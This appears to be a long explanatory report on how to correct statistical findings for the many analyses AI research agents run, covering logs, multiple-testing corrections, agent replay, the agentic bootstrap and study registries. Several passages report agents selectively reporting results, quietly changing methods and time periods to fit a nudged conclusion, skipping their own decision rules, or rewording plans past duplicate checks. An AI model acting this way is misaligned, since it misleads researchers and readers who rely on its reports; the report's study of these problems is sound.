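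Where the agent runs would affect how many analyses it could try. OpenSAFELY's researchers may not share unreleased results with outsiders, even by copying them out by hand, so an agent on a company's servers would have to wait for two people to check each output, which would limit it to a few looks at the results. An agent inside the secure environment could read each table as soon as a job finished and submit the next version within minutes. The log would record every attempt, but people would struggle to read thousands of versions of the code.

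OpenSAFELY records only code from the project's repository. Either arrangement would also log the exploratory runs that agents do before they save any script. The platform could add a sequestered sample too, because the same ehrQL query works on both TPP's and EMIS's databases. If both databases were open, an agent could develop its analysis on TPP's patients and run the final version once on EMIS's.

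Researchers could test how a log affects agents much more cheaply than how it affects people. They could repeat the simulated trial by Gunsilius and colleagues and tell half the agents that anyone will be able to read every analysis they run. If these agents report as many false findings as the others, a log would help only when someone reads it.

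## Correcting results for every analysis an agent attempted

A reader of an agent's log still has to decide how much to discount the reported result. If the log gives the p-value of every test, standard formulas can make that adjustment. But statisticians designed most of these formulas for tests chosen before anyone sees the data, and an agent adds tests as it goes.

### Corrections for a complete list

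Suppose a log contains 30 tests, and the agent reported the one with the smallest p-value, 0.004.

The Bonferroni correction multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. With 30 tests, a p-value of 0.004 becomes 0.12, which is not significant at the 5% level. The correction keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5%, however strongly the tests are correlated. It is only slightly too strict when the tests are independent. If no effects existed, the probability that the smallest of 30 independent p-values would be 0.004 or less is about 0.113, close to the corrected value of 0.12.

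Holm's method is slightly less strict than Bonferroni. It ranks the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/30, the next with 0.05/29 and so on, stopping at the first failure. The smallest p-value here, 0.004, is above 0.05/30 (0.00167), so no result is significant under Holm's method either. Holm can accept more results than Bonferroni only if the smallest p-value passes. If the two smallest were 0.0010 and 0.0017, Bonferroni would accept only the first, while Holm would accept both.

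The Benjamini-Hochberg method controls the false discovery rate instead. With m tests and a target rate of 5%, it ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the highest rank i at which the p-value is no greater than 0.05 × i/m. It then accepts that result and every result with a smaller p-value. Whether it accepts the result with a p-value of 0.004 therefore depends on the other p-values in the log. Suppose the four smallest are as follows and the other 26 are above 0.05.

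| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni cutoff | Holm cutoff | Benjamini-Hochberg cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004 | 0.00167 | 0.00167 | 0.00167 |
| 2 | 0.005 | 0.00167 | 0.00172 | 0.00333 |
| 3 | 0.006 | 0.00167 | 0.00179 | 0.00500 |
| 4 | 0.006 | 0.00167 | 0.00185 | 0.00667 |

The fourth result meets its Benjamini-Hochberg cutoff, so the method accepts all four, although the first three miss their own cutoffs. If the 0.004 result had been the only one below 0.05, the method would not have accepted it. The method's guarantee holds for independent tests and covers the four findings together, so it no longer applies if the agent selects only one of them to report.

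### Trading strategies

Investors have a similar problem when they test trading strategies on past prices, because the best of many useless strategies can look profitable. They often judge a strategy by its Sharpe ratio, which is its average return above a risk-free investment divided by the standard deviation of those returns. In 2014 David Bailey and Marcos López de Prado proposed the deflated Sharpe ratio, which allows for the number of strategies tried. It starts with the best ratio that N useless strategies would be expected to produce:

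SR₀ = √V × [(1 − γ) × Z(1 − 1/N) + γ × Z(1 − 1/(N × e))].

V is the variance of the Sharpe ratios across all the strategies tried, Z(x) is the point on the normal curve with a share x of the area to its left, γ is about 0.577 and e is about 2.718. The deflated ratio is then

DSR = Φ[(SR − SR₀) × √(T − 1) / √(1 − s × SR + (k − 1)/4 × SR²)],

where Φ is the area under the normal curve to the left of a point, SR is the chosen strategy's ratio per period, T is the number of periods, and s and k measure how lopsided and how prone to extremes its returns are.

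Suppose a strategy has an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.5 over five years of daily, normally distributed returns. If it was the only one tried, Φ is about 0.9996, which is very strong evidence that it beats a risk-free investment. But if it was the best of 100 strategies whose ratios differed only by chance, SR₀ is about 1.13 a year and the deflated ratio is about 0.80, well below the usual threshold of 0.95.

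The formula uses V as well as N, so the log has to contain the failed strategies' results, not just their number. Many logged strategies are small variations on one another, so N should be the effective number of independent strategies. Bailey and López de Prado suggest estimating it from the average correlation between strategies. With an average correlation of 0.5, 100 strategies count as about 50 independent ones.

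### Tests that arrive one after another

An agent rarely knows at the start how many tests it will run. It can instead divide the 5% among all possible tests in advance, for example by giving the j-th test a cutoff of 0.05 × 6/(π²j²). These cutoffs never add up to more than 0.05, however many tests the agent runs. But they shrink quickly, from 0.030 for the first test to 0.0003 for the tenth.

Online false discovery rate control is less strict, because each discovery raises the later cutoffs. A rule by Adel Javanmard and Andrea Montanari multiplies each cutoff by one plus the number of discoveries so far, so three discoveries would raise the cutoff for the tenth test from 0.0003 to 0.0012. The proof assumes independent p-values, which is more realistic for a company that runs a new experiment every week than for an agent that keeps testing one dataset. The log also has to record the order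 of the tests, because otherwise someone could reorder them afterwards, with the smallest p-values first, to raise the later cutoffs.

E-values are another way to handle a sequence of tests. An e-value is a nonnegative number that averages at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. It works like the payout on a fair one-dollar bet against the null hypothesis, so a large payout is evidence against it. If the null hypothesis is true, an analyst who keeps reinvesting her winnings in new fair bets has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. She can therefore check after every test and stop whenever she likes.

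POPPER, the hypothesis-testing agent that Fa and Culjak discuss, uses e-values in this way. Jin (2025), in *POPPER*, gives the example of whether the gene LRRC32 is a drug target for ulcerative colitis, a bowel disease. The null hypothesis is that it isn't. One language model proposes something that should follow from the null hypothesis, such as that the gene is not especially active in the cells involved in the disease. Another model tests this on existing data and reports a p-value. The system converts it to an e-value with the formula

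e = κ × p^(κ − 1),

where κ is a constant between 0 and 1, and multiplies it by those from earlier rounds. It rejects the null hypothesis when the product reaches 1/α, or 20 at the 5% level.

With κ = 0.5, p-values of 0.01, 0.50, 0.02 and 0.05 become e-values of 5, 0.71, 3.5 and 2.2. Their running product first passes 20 in the fourth round. The unsuccessful second round lowers the product, so an agent that left out failed rounds would break the guarantee.

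According to Jin, this guarantee requires that each implication follow from the null hypothesis and that each e-value be valid given the data used in earlier rounds. For the first condition, POPPER uses a separate check to rate whether each proposed test is relevant. This check proved important for controlling errors when the developers shuffled the data so that every hypothesis was null. For the second, POPPER shows the model that designs the tests only a description of the data and does not reuse raw data across rounds.

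The first condition is harder to guarantee. LRRC32 could be very active in those cells for reasons unrelated to treatment, and the e-values would grow even though the gene was not a drug target. A reader could not find this mistake even from a complete log of the tests.

An agent that analyses the same data 30 times can't multiply the e-values, but it can average them if it fixed the list of analyses beforehand. The average is a valid e-value even if the tests are correlated. With κ = 0.5, the smallest p-value in the example, 0.004, converts to an e-value of 7.9, so the average of all 30 can't exceed 7.9 and falls well short of 20.

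### Why a count is not enough

Multiplying the p-value by 30 can be far too strict, because tests on the same data are often correlated. If the log includes the code and the data come from a randomised experiment, a reader can shuffle the treatment labels thousands of times, rerun all 30 tests each time and record the smallest p-value. The corrected p-value is the share of shuffles in which that smallest value is 0.004 or less, and it accounts for the correlation between tests.

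This correction assumes the agent would have run the same 30 tests on any version of the data. When Gunsilius and colleagues gave GPT-6.1-Sol the minimum-wage data, it counted 26 regressions and applied Holm's method, which raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70. In 200 runs on data with shuffled treatment labels, Sol reported between 12 and 1,252 tests. In 25% to 36% of its reruns on parts of the data, it settled on an analysis that was not among the original 26.

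A valid Bonferroni correction would have to cover every analysis that Sol might have reported on some version of the data. Sol and the other reruns produced 129 different analyses, but correcting for 38 already raises the p-value from 0.027 to 1. Correcting for only the agent's own list would therefore erase the finding, even though that list was too short to make the p-value valid.

Agents also apply these corrections inconsistently. In the simulated trial with no real effects, Sol and both Claude models corrected nearly all their significant findings, while GPT-6-Luna corrected only 58%. In a version of the trial with a real effect, Sol reported the same analysis in 49 datasets. It corrected for 18 tests in 40 of them and made no correction in the other nine. After Sol's own corrections, 30 of the 49 true findings remained significant, compared with 39 under a correction based on how often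 Sol chose that analysis.

Ideas that an agent drops before running any code are even harder to count. The agent might read the list of variables, decide that debt is unlikely to show an effect, and never test it. No formula based on the logged tests can account for that decision.

### Replaying the agent

Gunsilius and colleagues avoid counting tests altogether, by using reruns of the agent like those in their minimum-wage study. Their method corrects one reported p-value, u, in five steps:

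1. The agent analyses the full dataset and reports an analysis, its code and u.
2. The researcher draws many smaller random samples from the data, without repeating any person within a sample, and runs the reported code on each. This is cheap because it does not involve the agent.
3. She sorts the samples into favourable ones, where that code gives a p-value of u or less, and unfavourable ones, where it gives a larger one.
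4. She gives samples from each group to fresh copies of the agent, with the original instructions. Each copy states its statistical model and null hypothesis, then compares them with the original agent's.
5. She calculates a₁, the share of copies that chose the original analysis on favourable samples, and a₀, the share that chose it on unfavourable ones.

The corrected p-value is

u × a₁ / (u × a₁ + (1 − u) × a₀).

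Suppose u = 0.03, a₁ = 0.6 and a₀ = 0.2. In 1,000 datasets with no real effect, a valid test gives a p-value of 0.03 or less in about 30. The agent would report the analysis in 18 of those (60%) and in 194 of the other 970 (20%). So 18 of the 212 datasets where it reported the analysis, or 8.5%, would have a p-value that small, and the corrected p-value is 0.085. If the results had no influence on the agent's choice, a₁ and a₀ would be equal and the p-value would stay at 0.03.

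The new samples have to look natural to the agent. Sampling with replacement would repeat some people, and the agent might notice. In early trials, agents noticed when the codebook gave the wrong sample size and spent time trying to explain it, so the researchers edited the codebook to match each sample.

In the simulations, the corrected test counted a finding only if the upper 95% confidence bound of its p-value was below 0.05.

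| Design | Significant before correction | Significant after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated trial, no effect (99 datasets) | 98.0% | 5.1% |
| Three real experiments with a fake or shuffled treatment (102 datasets) | 97.1% | 5.9% |
| Simulated trial, employment raised by 6.2 points (99 datasets) | 100% | 49.5% |
| Simulated trial, employment raised by 9.6 points (99 datasets) | 100% | 87.9% |

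The correction brings false positives close to 5%, though with about 100 datasets in each design the true rate could easily be a few points higher. It also misses some real effects. A test of employment specified in advance would have detected the smaller effect 78.8% of the time and the larger one 99.0%, so a researcher who already knows which outcome matters should still preregister it.

The low false-positive rate is also partly due to cases where the method can't give an estimate. In 19 of the 99 datasets from the simulated trial with no effect, no copy repeated the original analysis, and the method sets the p-value to 1 when that happens.

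### What the replay method assumes and costs

The method works only if the agent would choose the reported analysis reasonably often. A request such as "find me something interesting" may lead it to a different analysis every time. The data must consist of independent units, such as people or whole countries, so the current version doesn't cover time series or maps. The reported test must be valid when chosen in advance, and the agent must describe its analysis accurately. For the minimum-wage study, Gunsilius and colleagues had a stronger model check whether the analyses matched.

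The proofs also assume that results influence the agent's choices in much the same way in small samples as in the full dataset. The agent might notice a modest effect on another outcome among 2,000 people but miss it among 200, and running more copies would not fix that. The proofs also require the samples to be a tiny fraction of the data, but the immigration study used 16 of 46 countries and the minimum-wage study used 150 of 410 restaurants. I expect the correction to be less reliable in those studies than in the simulated trial, although its errors are unknown because nobody knows the true answer.

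Finally, the original instructions must not depend on the data. If a researcher reads the results and asks for another analysis, her choice becomes part of the selection, and it can't be replayed. The same is true if she runs the agent ten times and keeps the best report.

Most of the computation goes into running the agent. The simulations used 240 to 640 copies for each finding, and the minimum-wage study used 3,000. In some experiments the agent took up to 157,000 times as long to choose an analysis as the computer took to run it. Gunsilius and colleagues cut the number of copies needed by a factor of three to five by using a small pilot to decide how many to run on favourable and unfavourable samples.

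On real data, the corrections were moderate. Luna's minimum-wage p-value rose from 0.025 to 0.043, but its upper bound was 0.052, so the result narrowly missed significance. Its immigration p-value rose from 0.012 to 0.030 and remained significant.

### Comparing a result with other possible analyses

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, also rerun agents, but they keep the data fixed and vary the analysis. Their method, the agentic bootstrap, has a language model write several personas with opposing beliefs about a question, plus a neutral one. Agents with these personas then try about 100 analyses each, and the system logs all of them. Another model rejects analyses with serious errors. The rest form a reference distribution, which shows how unusual a reported result t₀ is:

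m = 2 × min{Pr(T ≤ t₀), Pr(T ≥ t₀)}.

Here T is the result of an analysis drawn at random from the distribution. A small m-value means that few of the agents' analyses gave a result as extreme as the reported one.

For the immigration question, 60 agent runs produced over 6,000 analyses, of which 4,392 passed the review. The runs cost about $100 in total, and the resulting distribution can be used to judge any claim about that question. At the same $1.68 per run, 640 replays for a single finding would cost about $1,100, though the price would differ for another agent and task.

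Miao and colleagues compared 897 estimates by 42 human teams with this distribution. Of these, 13.5% had an m-value below 0.05, compared with the 5% expected if the teams had drawn their analyses at random from it. Among statistically significant estimates, the share was 40% for the human teams and 16.7% for the agents. The researchers interpret this as a sign of substantial selective reporting.

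That may be right, but the human estimates did not go through the review that the agents' analyses did. The agents' methods also covered only about 80% of the human estimates. A team that underestimated its standard errors would land in the extreme tail without selecting among analyses. One human estimate was 12.2 standard errors below zero, so I suspect the standard error as much as the choice of analysis.

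The m-value also depends on which personas the researcher includes. Adding a more extreme one could make an extreme result look ordinary. Gunsilius and colleagues calculated an unremarkable m-value of 0.23 for Luna's immigration finding, although their replays showed that Luna was 2.4 times as likely to choose that analysis when it gave a strong result as it was overall. The m-value and the replays measure different things. A false finding can also have a large m-value if chance creates a pattern in the data that many reasonable analyses pick up.

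| Method | What it holds fixed | What it varies | What a small value means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni or Holm | The list of tests | The data, in theory | The best result is unlikely to be luck, if the list was fixed in advance |
| Replay | The agent and its instructions | The data | The result is unlikely to be luck, even allowing for how the agent chose it |
| Agentic bootstrap | The data | The analysis | Few other defensible analyses give such an extreme result |

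### What logs have revealed

Logs can show how a search went wrong as well as how many analyses it included. Miao and colleagues had each agent try ten analyses in each of ten rounds. In the first round, agents with opposing beliefs got nearly the same results. Their results diverged as each side explored analysis choices that suited its beliefs, and diverged further when each agent picked one result to report.

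Two agents found almost the same negative link between immigration and support for welfare. The agent with anti-immigration instructions recorded it as a consistent pattern. The agent with pro-immigration instructions suspected that differences between countries explained it and planned to adjust for them. A competent analyst could have responded either way, and counting tests would not distinguish between the two responses. These agents ran on an older Claude model, and newer models have not shown the same bias.

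A log of estimates can also omit how an agent draws a conclusion from them, as in the immigration experiment by Alizadeh and colleagues. When instructed to favour the hypothesis, Claude Code quoted a decision rule from its own plan in only 2 of 20 conclusions, compared with 10 of 20 under neutral instructions. Correcting every p-value would not have changed those conclusions, so a reader needs the plan and the conclusion as well as the log.

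Conversations with an agent can reveal intentions that the code doesn't. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* comes from Meta, where staff use an agent to examine A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product on randomly chosen users. One person asked the agent, "Is there any 7-day period where [treatment group] is stat-sig?" Another said that removing a certain date would make the result significant and asked whether there was a valid reason to remove it. Such requests occasionally succeeded.

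A four-week experiment contains 22 overlapping seven-day periods, so the first request amounts to a search through 22 correlated tests. The problem is obvious from the request, but if the agent reported only the best week, the result would look like an ordinary comparison.

Meta's agent already had strong controls on accuracy. Ordinary code calculates every number in its reports, and the system blocks a report if a table or figure can't be traced to its source. These controls don't prevent someone from choosing the most favourable week. Meta now audits completed sessions for searches across measures or time periods, and for exclusions added or experiments extended after the results were known. Staff may look anywhere when debugging, but they are supposed to base launch decisions on measures and a duration fixed beforehand. The paper doesn't report how many sessions the audit flagged or whether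 such requests became rarer.

### Who keeps the log, and what it can miss

An agent's own account is the least reliable log, because nobody can correct for a test that the agent left out. The program that runs the agent can keep a more reliable log by recording every command and its output where the agent can't edit them. But the researcher usually controls that program, so she can start ten sessions, delete nine and submit a complete log of the tenth.

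The company that supplies the model may have records of all ten, but she could use another company's model for some of them. An organisation that holds the data and runs all the analyses, as OpenSAFELY does, can record every run, whichever agent wrote the code. It won't see the conversations unless they also take place on its platform. No organisation can keep a complete log of the analyses run on a public survey that anyone can download.

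Mossel (2026), in *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism*, asks researchers who credit a discovery to an AI system to publish the full record of prompts and responses. Mossel's concern is whether the system reasoned its way to a result or copied it, but counting the analyses an agent attempted raises the same practical problems. Many models carry summaries from one conversation to the next, so a single transcript may not show where an idea came from. Researchers are also less likely to report failed attempts than successful ones.

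Even a full transcript leaves out some of the agent's reasoning. Gunsilius and colleagues could read only summaries of the GPT models' reasoning, and they expect that most of the comparison between analyses happens in the part they couldn't see. In the minimum-wage study, 94% of the agents had looked at the data within the first tenth of their work. The log records this, but not which analyses they ruled out as a result.

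Replay avoids this gap because it requires only observing the agent's choice, not knowing the reasons for it. The log must still include the exact instructions, the data, the tools and the model version. Mossel points out that companies update most major models continuously, so even the original team may be unable to repeat its own experiment. Researchers could therefore correct a finding by replay only while the same model is still available.

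## Registries when AI systems register and run studies in large numbers

Replaying an agent can correct one finding from one study, but it doesn't help readers of a registry with thousands of studies. Most of the significant findings there can be false even if every researcher preregistered, followed the plan and reported honestly. This happens when people test many unlikely hypotheses, which is easier when each study takes little work. Pepinsky (2026), in *Agentic AI and Social Science Research Practice*, describes getting a draft article from a dataset and its codebook in about ten minutes. In Anthropic's survey of 1,260 social scientists, those who used coding agents posted more working papers, although productive researchers may have been quicker to adopt the agents.

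### How cheap tests dilute true findings

The earlier example of the false discovery rate assumed that 10% of the tested hypotheses are true, with a 5% significance threshold and 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting a true effect). Under those assumptions, 64% of the significant findings are true.

If only 10 of 1,000 hypotheses are true, studies with the same threshold and power detect 8 of them on average and produce about 50 false positives, so only 14% of the significant findings are true. If π is the share of tested hypotheses that are true, the share of significant findings that are true is

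0.8π / (0.8π + 0.05 × (1 − π)).

In 2005 the medical researcher John Ioannidis used a similar calculation to argue that most published research findings are false.

Running more studies could lower π. A researcher who can run one study a year will probably test the hypothesis she considers most promising, but with an agent she can also test the hundredth on her list. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, expect the cost of producing a hypothesis to approach zero while the cost of testing it in the physical world stays high. Nobody seems to have measured π for agents, so the fall from 10% to 1% is only an illustration.

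### Several registrations of one study

A researcher can register several versions of the same study and publish only one that works, and the published paper will still match its registration. Following Nosek and colleagues' advice to report every attempt would prevent this, but registration doesn't enforce that advice.

The table gives the share of published findings that are true in three situations. In the second situation, the researcher registers five versions of each study, runs each on a separate sample and publishes one significant result if she gets any. In the third, she runs one version and publishes only if a repeat on new data is significant in the same direction.

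| Tested hypotheses that are true | One study | Best of five registered versions | One study and a successful repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64% | 33% | 98% |
| 1% | 14% | 4% | 84% |

The last column shows that making tests easy to run would do little harm if new data were equally easy to collect, but often they aren't. Tomašev and colleagues point out that trials need volunteers, whose supply is limited, and that more personalised treatments would divide the same patients into smaller groups. An agent can search old health records with very little effort, but these records mostly reveal correlations rather than causes.

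### Many teams on one dataset

Teams that use the same open dataset also share its chance patterns. In 2020 the neuroscientist William Thompson and colleagues used the term "dataset decay" for the buildup of false positives as researchers run successive tests on such a dataset. If 100 teams each test one preregistered hypothesis at a 5% threshold, and none of the hypotheses is true, five teams on average will report a false positive. Each team corrects only for its own single test, so the hundredth team uses the same threshold as the first.

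These errors can also seem to confirm one another. If a survey happened to recruit unusually healthy coffee drinkers, its data will make coffee seem to protect against many illnesses. Ten teams using the survey to study ten illnesses would publish results that look consistent but all come from the same unrepresentative sample.

Thompson and colleagues considered ways to tighten the significance threshold as the number of tests grows. In one, each test uses up half of the remaining error allowance, so the first team must reach p < 0.025 and the tenth p < 0.00005. Another returns some of the allowance after each discovery, as the online methods for an agent's own tests do. Both need a record of every test, including unpublished ones, and both penalise later teams, even those with better hypotheses.

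The US National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) shows how quickly the tests can accumulate. Anyone can download its data, which cover diet, blood tests and illnesses. In 2025 Tulsi Suchak and colleagues at the University of Surrey counted papers that used the data to link a single factor to a health condition. Researchers published about four a year from 2014 to 2021, and 190 between January and early October 2024. Suchak and colleagues took 28 of the associations, all with depression, and corrected them together for the false discovery rate. Only 13 remained significant.

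That correction was probably too lenient, since it covered only published associations and not those that researchers tried and dropped. Some papers also used only a few of the available survey years without explaining why. The surge began around the time chatbots became widely available, and AI may have helped write many of the papers, but the counts can't show how many.

### Automated policy evaluations

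The Social Catalyst Lab at the University of Zurich runs the Autonomous Policy Evaluation project (APE), in which AI agents write complete economics papers from public data. The economist Scott Cunningham collected all 651 of its papers for an analysis published in March 2026. By 13 April the project had 1,000 papers, according to *Following the Crowd* (Zampa, 2026).

The pipeline runs mainly on Claude Code with Opus 4.6. It proposes a question, fetches and analyses data, and writes the paper, and other models review the drafts. A Gemini model then judges the finished papers in matches against articles from leading economics journals. On the Elo scale used in chess, the AI papers averaged 1263 and the human ones 1743, so an average AI paper would win about 6% of its matches against an average human one. The catalogue entry *Project APE* (2026) notes the lab's warning that nobody should base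 policy on the papers.

The entry lists eight stages, from proposing a hypothesis to checking that the code reproduces the results, and preregistration is not one of them. The lab publishes its papers, code, data and failures, and a summary of its methods, also called *Project APE*, mentions a version history of the files. That history could show whether an agent wrote its plan before it fetched the data, but a reader would have to check each paper.

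The history could also show changes that the pipeline encourages. The agent switches to another question if data are unavailable, and it revises its paper in response to reviews. The judge is told to reward a credible method even when the result is null, but to penalise failed placebo tests, which look for an effect where none should exist. An agent told about a failed placebo test could change the analysis until the test passes.

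Cunningham asked whether the 651 papers showed signs of p-hacking. Personal Learnings' *Scott's Mixtape*, an unofficial digest of his newsletter, reports that he later retracted his main claim because rounding had produced the pattern behind it. Papers print estimates and standard errors to only a few digits, so an estimate printed as 0.02 with a standard error of 0.01 gives a z-statistic of exactly 2, just above the 1.96 threshold, even if the unrounded z-statistic was below it.

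A test that found no sign of p-hacking would not have shown that the agents avoided it either. Data Colada, a blog on research methods, shows that p-hacking makes p-values pile up near the significance threshold only when each change to the analysis moves the p-value slightly and the analyst stops once it crosses the threshold. In its simulated example, two literatures both had a false-positive rate of about 30%, but the usual tests would detect p-hacking in only one.

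The papers may also crowd into the same areas. Zampa found that AI papers did better in the tournament when their topics had many existing publications, while the 41 human papers showed no such pattern. That could partly reflect the judge's preference for familiar subjects. But if agents really do their best work on well-studied questions, and their operators notice, more agents will run tests on the same datasets. Such questions might, however, have a higher π than the strange hypotheses an agent could invent instead. *HLER* (2026), which describes a rival system with human checkpoints, lists hallucinated hypotheses and limited feasibility checks as problems of fully automated research.

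### The alphaXiv experiment

The research platform alphaXiv and several universities ran a larger experiment from August to November 2026. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes how agents from 35 human laboratories wrote 936 studies in twelve weeks, mostly about small language models. About two-thirds of the agents ran on Claude models. The agents reviewed one another's work and kept a ledger that linked 1.92 million reported numbers, about 2,050 per study, to the output files behind them.

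Maier's account mentions no preregistration. The ledger makes it hard to invent a number, and agents that recomputed headline findings from the saved files reproduced every one they tested. But an agent can link every number in its paper to a real file and still omit a run that gave a different answer.

Agents reported support for their main hypothesis in only 22.6% of the studies, or about 212. The organisers gave negative results the same credit as positive ones, and other agents cited negative results just as often. If each study had been one valid test at the 5% threshold, chance could account for at most about 47 of the 212, so at least three-quarters of the supported hypotheses would be true. This is a best case, because nobody fixed the tests in advance and not every study rested on a single significance test.

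Of 552 abstracts with null results, 68% treated the lack of significance as proof that there was no effect. A collection of studies can therefore mislead readers about what doesn't work as well as about what does, especially if the studies are small.

One laboratory started a journal whose agents handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65, or less than four cents each. Reviewers who read only the text caught the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts, but they raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions. Running the code worked much better. A guest editor turned 276 criticisms into scripts and ran them on the deposited data. The main conclusion was overturned by 77 of the 156 major criticisms and 24 of the 120 supposedly minor ones. A registry could afford to have a model read every submission, but these results suggest it would learn more by running the analyses.

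Many of the agents used the same models and shared blind spots, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent teams. Cunningham found something similar when he gave 300 Claude agents data on the minimum wage. According to Personal Learnings, the agents he had nudged towards a negative effect on employment quietly changed their methods and time periods, and their estimates became more negative. A registry listing 300 such studies would seem to contain overwhelming evidence.

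### Publishing the counts

A registry could show beside each study how many other studies the same team has registered and how many others have used the same dataset. Clinical trial registries already let anyone look up a sponsor's other trials. The registries that psychologists use reveal less, because registrations can stay private indefinitely on AsPredicted and for up to four years on OSF. These registries could still publish the number of private registrations without revealing their contents.

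Counting by team works only if the registry knows who is behind each account. One person can run hundreds of agents, so the registry should count by the person or organisation that pays for them. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that agents may need reputations that others can verify cryptographically, and a registry could use something similar to link each agent to its owner.

If every study also reported its result, the registry could publish the share of tests that were significant. On average, false positives can't exceed 5% of all tests, so dividing 5% by this share gives an upper limit on the fraction of findings that are false. In the example with 10% true hypotheses, 12.5% of tests are significant, and at most 40% of those findings are false (the real figure is 36%). With 1% true hypotheses, only 5.75% are significant, and the limit rises to 87%. A reader who saw that only 6% of an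 agent operator's tests were significant would know not to trust those findings. The calculation doesn't require an estimate of π, but it fails if people leave out null results.

### Error control across a registry

The Benjamini-Hochberg method could in principle treat all the studies in a registry as one list. In a registry of 10,000 independent tests, where 1% concern real effects and each test of a real effect has 80% power at the usual threshold of p < 0.05, the cutoff would have to fall to about p = 0.00006 to hold the share of false findings to 5%. The studies would detect only about 11 of the 100 real effects instead of 80, and would need roughly three times as many participants to detect 80 again.

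It is also unclear which studies belong on the same list. A test of a reading programme shouldn't become harder to pass because somebody registered 5,000 tests about vitamins. The method is easy to manipulate because anyone could loosen the cutoff for other tests by registering hundreds that are certain to succeed, such as whether taller people weigh more. Correcting within one dataset or one operator's studies makes more sense, though an operator could still loosen the cutoff in the same way.

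### Fees and limits

Registration fees reduce the incentive to test unlikely hypotheses. Suppose a significant finding is worth $1,000 to a researcher and testing costs nothing. Testing a false hypothesis is then worth $50, because it has a 5% chance of producing a significant finding. Testing a hypothesis with a 10% chance of being true is worth $125. A fee of $125 per registration would therefore make it unprofitable to test any hypothesis with less than a 10% chance of being true.

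Cunningham has proposed that journals charge higher submission fees, with different prices for different authors, to deal with the large number of AI-assisted papers. Fees would be harder for registries to use because registration is usually voluntary outside medicine. Researchers who didn't want to pay could skip registration, so a fee might mostly discourage honest people. Fees could work if journals required registration or if dataset holders charged for each analysis. OpenSAFELY already does something similar, but its £25,000 charge covers a whole project rather than each test.

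*A Society of Researchers* (2026) proposes rationing the research itself. Agents acting as principal investigators would compete for a fixed pool of computing power through calls, review and grants, and a human would decide how much to allocate. This would probably raise π if the reviewers can recognise promising hypotheses. But it would restrain only agents that depend on the pool, and analysing a published dataset often takes very little computing power.

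### Hashed registration of every run

An operator can also register the agent instead of each hypothesis. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) evaluates a research agent that chooses its own questions. After a pilot run, the team froze the system and registered a hash of every file, along with the models, settings and time limits. They planned five runs and promised to report every run whose start message they sent, without excluding or repeating any after seeing a result.

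That promise addresses the problem of registering many versions and publishing one. But after seeing the results of three runs, the team amended its plan to count the pilot as the first run. The final evaluation still covers five papers, so the pilot apparently replaced one of the planned runs. The team disclosed the change, but it shows why a registry should issue the run numbers itself. If the server that holds the data numbered each run and released data only to numbered runs, a missing run would leave a visible gap in the numbering.

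An instruction to the agent would be a weaker way to enforce this. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* reports that Meta's rules hold where the agent's output passes through code that the company controls. An agent that doesn't load an instruction won't follow it, and nothing signals the failure.

Hashing every proposal still doesn't solve the 14% problem, because a complete and unalterable registry can consist mostly of hopeless hypotheses. New data would help more. NHANES recruits different people in each survey cycle, so a registry could accept hypotheses that agents developed on one cycle's data and test them on the next cycle's, correcting for the number accepted. That would delay each finding by years, but agents would lose most of the advantage of running thousands of tests on the old data.

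### Changes in 2025 and 2026

Publishers and preprint servers have moved faster than study registries. In 2025 PLOS and Frontiers tightened their rules for papers based on open health datasets. In March 2026 SocArXiv, a preprint server for the social sciences, adopted an *AI Policy* (2026) that moves it further from an "accept almost everything" approach. The policy cites the limited time of SocArXiv's volunteer moderators and the needs of scholars who rely on its papers, and notes that other outlets, such as aiXiv, accept work written by AI.

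These rules filter finished papers, so they reduce the number of papers readers have to sort through, but they don't show how many analyses were run before each one. The major study registries don't appear to have announced comparable rules for agents. The closest thing to a limit on mass registration is AsPredicted's block on near-duplicate submissions, which Thomas and colleagues mention, and an agent could probably get around it by rewording the plan.
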